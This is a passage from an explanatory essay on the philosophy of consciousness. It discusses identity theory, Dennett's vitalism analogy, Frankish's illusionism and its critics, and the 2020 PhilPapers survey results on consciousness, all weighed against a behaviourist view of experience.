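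Carruthers may be right that people would feel a gap even if they had a complete theory. But they would also feel it if the theory left something out, so the feeling is not good evidence either way. The comparison with astronomy is also less reassuring than it looks, because the sun's apparent movement is itself something people experience. Carruthers relies on inner states that represent the world or the person's own mind, so even if he succeeds, he will not have shown that experience is a pattern of behaviour.

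### Whether an identity needs explaining

Some materialists think that the hard problem comes from asking about consciousness in the wrong way. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, objects to asking why brain processes "give rise to" experience. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is a separate thing. But H₂O doesn't give rise to water, and the books on his shelves don't give rise to his library. If pain simply is a brain process, there is no second thing for the process to produce. This resembles Ryle's reply to the visitor who had seen the colleges and asked where the University was.

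Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that identities do not need explaining. We can ask why people believe that water is H₂O, but if we ask why water is H₂O, the only answer is that this is what water is. On their view, if evidence about the brain and general arguments for physicalism gave us good reason to identify pain with a certain brain process, there would be no further question about why that process is pain.

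Chalmers replies that someone who knew every physical fact could work out that rivers contain water and cells contain genes, but not that anybody was in pain. We would have to accept the link between pain and the brain process without deriving it from anything more basic, which scientists otherwise do only with fundamental laws. Such laws connect distinct things, so he thinks the link would be a fundamental law and not an identity. Carruthers partly agrees, because "water is H₂O" is a good explanation only if we can use it to explain why water is liquid, boils when it does and dissolves things.

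According to Papineau, people find consciousness puzzling because most of them already believe that the mind and the brain are distinct, and so wonder how one produces the other. Their puzzlement does not come from failing to deduce consciousness from physics, since few of them have tried. He notes that Levine had come to a similar view by 2004. If Papineau is right, the apparent mystery of consciousness is poor evidence that it is not physical. He still has to explain why so many people believe that the mind and the brain are distinct, which he regards as a question for empirical research.

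None of this helps the view that pain is behaviour, because the identity is between pain and a process in the brain. Rachlin could claim that pain is identical to a pattern of overt behaviour and that this identity needs no explanation either, but he would still need evidence for it. Patients who are conscious but paralysed during an operation seem to be in pain without the behaviour, though their brains are active.

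### The comparison with vitalism

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett argues that Chalmers's division of the problems of consciousness into easy and hard misdirects researchers and creates the illusion of a further problem. He parodies it by imagining a vitalist, someone who thinks that living things depend on a special life force, telling biologists that reproduction, development and growth are only the easy problems of life, and that the hard problem is life itself. Biologists no longer think there is such a further problem, and Dennett suspects that the hard problem of consciousness will disappear in the same way.

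Chalmers answers that most real vitalists agreed that growth, reproduction and the rest were what needed explaining, but doubted that any physical mechanism could carry out these functions. Biologists refuted them by finding the mechanisms. The English philosopher C. D. Broad, a vitalist, thought that being alive meant behaving in certain ways. But in 1925 he argued that even an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability could not deduce the smell of ammonia from facts about its atoms.

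Chalmers seems to be right about the history. Dennett's comparison is a useful warning that a question can seem to remain when there is nothing more to ask about, but it does not show that this has happened with consciousness. People with toothache seem to have evidence that there is more to toothache than behaviour such as holding their jaws, while we have no evidence that there is more to being alive than what living things do.

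### Illusionism

Illusionists think this apparent evidence is misleading. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares experience with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If somebody seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics, look for a known force that explained it, or try to find out how the trick worked. Frankish recommends the third approach for consciousness. In his view, people have experiences, but these lack the special private feel that Chalmers wants to explain. They have complicated physical properties, which people misrepresent as simple and indescribable when they look inward.

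One of his examples is the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid triangle that could not exist. The psychologist Richard Gregory designed an object that looks like this triangle from one position and like an awkward open structure from any other. Someone who always stood in the right place might think it could not be made of ordinary materials. Illusionists think people are in the same situation with their own brain states, since they can look inward from only one point of view.

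Frankish supports his case with zombies, who would insist as firmly as we do that they were conscious, although they were not. We can explain what they say without supposing that they have any special feels, and the same explanation should work for us. So people's belief in such feels is no evidence that the feels exist. This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts that zombies are possible, but Papineau can avoid it by identifying the feel of pain with a brain process that makes people talk about pain.

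As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, Frankish's view differs from eliminativism about experience, because he does not deny that people have experiences. He also thinks that people can go on talking about how things feel. Someone who calls King Lear's anguish heartbreaking is not making a mistake or talking about the actor's gestures, even though nobody on the stage was in anguish. This is close to Toon's idea that the inner world is a useful fiction.

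Critics of illusionism usually reply that an illusion is itself an experience, so anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain. Searle wrote of consciousness that "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Frankish answers that "seeming to be in pain" can mean either having an experience that feels like pain, which would be pain, or representing oneself as having such an experience. He thinks a brain could do the second without anything being felt. This answer makes illusionism consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who is sure that their toothache is more than a representation.

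Chalmers adds that an explanation of why people talk about consciousness might remove our reason for attributing it to others, but not our reason for believing in our own. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), a reply to his critics, Frankish accepts that people have this powerful intuition, but thinks it wiser not to trust it while we know so little about the brain. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true. But he rejects physicalism, partly because he thinks combining it with illusionism would undermine the evidence for our picture of the physical world. Mandik, in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), is sceptical of the dispute because it depends on technical terms, such as "qualia" and "what-it's-like-ness", that philosophers define in terms of one another.

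Illusionists don't have to explain why brain activity produces a special feel, but they do have to explain why people are so convinced that it does. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. A solution would have to show how the brain can represent a feel as rich and vivid without containing anything that has that feel, and why the illusion persists in people who have stopped believing in it.

Illusionists must also say which creatures have the illusion. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) argues that they must explain why some neural structures produce it and others do not. This is very like the question of why only some brain activity is conscious. Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* notes that similar activity in the spinal cord and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is not associated with consciousness. Illusionists could look for the difference in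 how the brain keeps track of its own states, which scientists know how to investigate, but Frankish does not claim to have a detailed theory.

The solution will affect whether illusionism helps the collective view. Frankish leaves open whether looking inward produces representations in the brain or leads directly to dispositions to make judgements about one's experience. If it leads directly to dispositions, what seemed to be left over would be further dispositions, such as Ann's tendency to think that nobody could know how angry she feels. Ryle could include these in his description of her. If there are inner representations, an account of experience has to include something that goes on inside her.

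### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers survey went to 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the percentages need not add up to 100.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Consciousness (about 1,020 answers) | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
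| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? (about 1,000 answers) | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |
| Zombies (about 1,610 answers) | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 22.5% |

Functionalists define conscious states by their causal roles, identity theorists equate them with brain states, and panpsychists think experience exists throughout nature, even in its simplest parts. The survey did not list the view that consciousness is a pattern of behaviour.

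Far more philosophers believe there is a hard problem of consciousness than accept dualism. Many who believe in the hard problem probably think consciousness is physical but puzzling, which fits the popularity of the view that zombies are conceivable but not possible. Among those who took both this survey and its 2009 predecessor, the view that zombies are possible gained about three points relative to the alternatives. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited took part, and most of those who answered the questions about consciousness and the hard problem had volunteered to answer more than the required number, so the figures may not be typical of the profession.

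The survey also asked about states such as belief and desire. Of the respondents, 46.5% favoured a representational account, but 31.5% favoured a dispositional one, the kind that Ryle and Schwitzgebel give.
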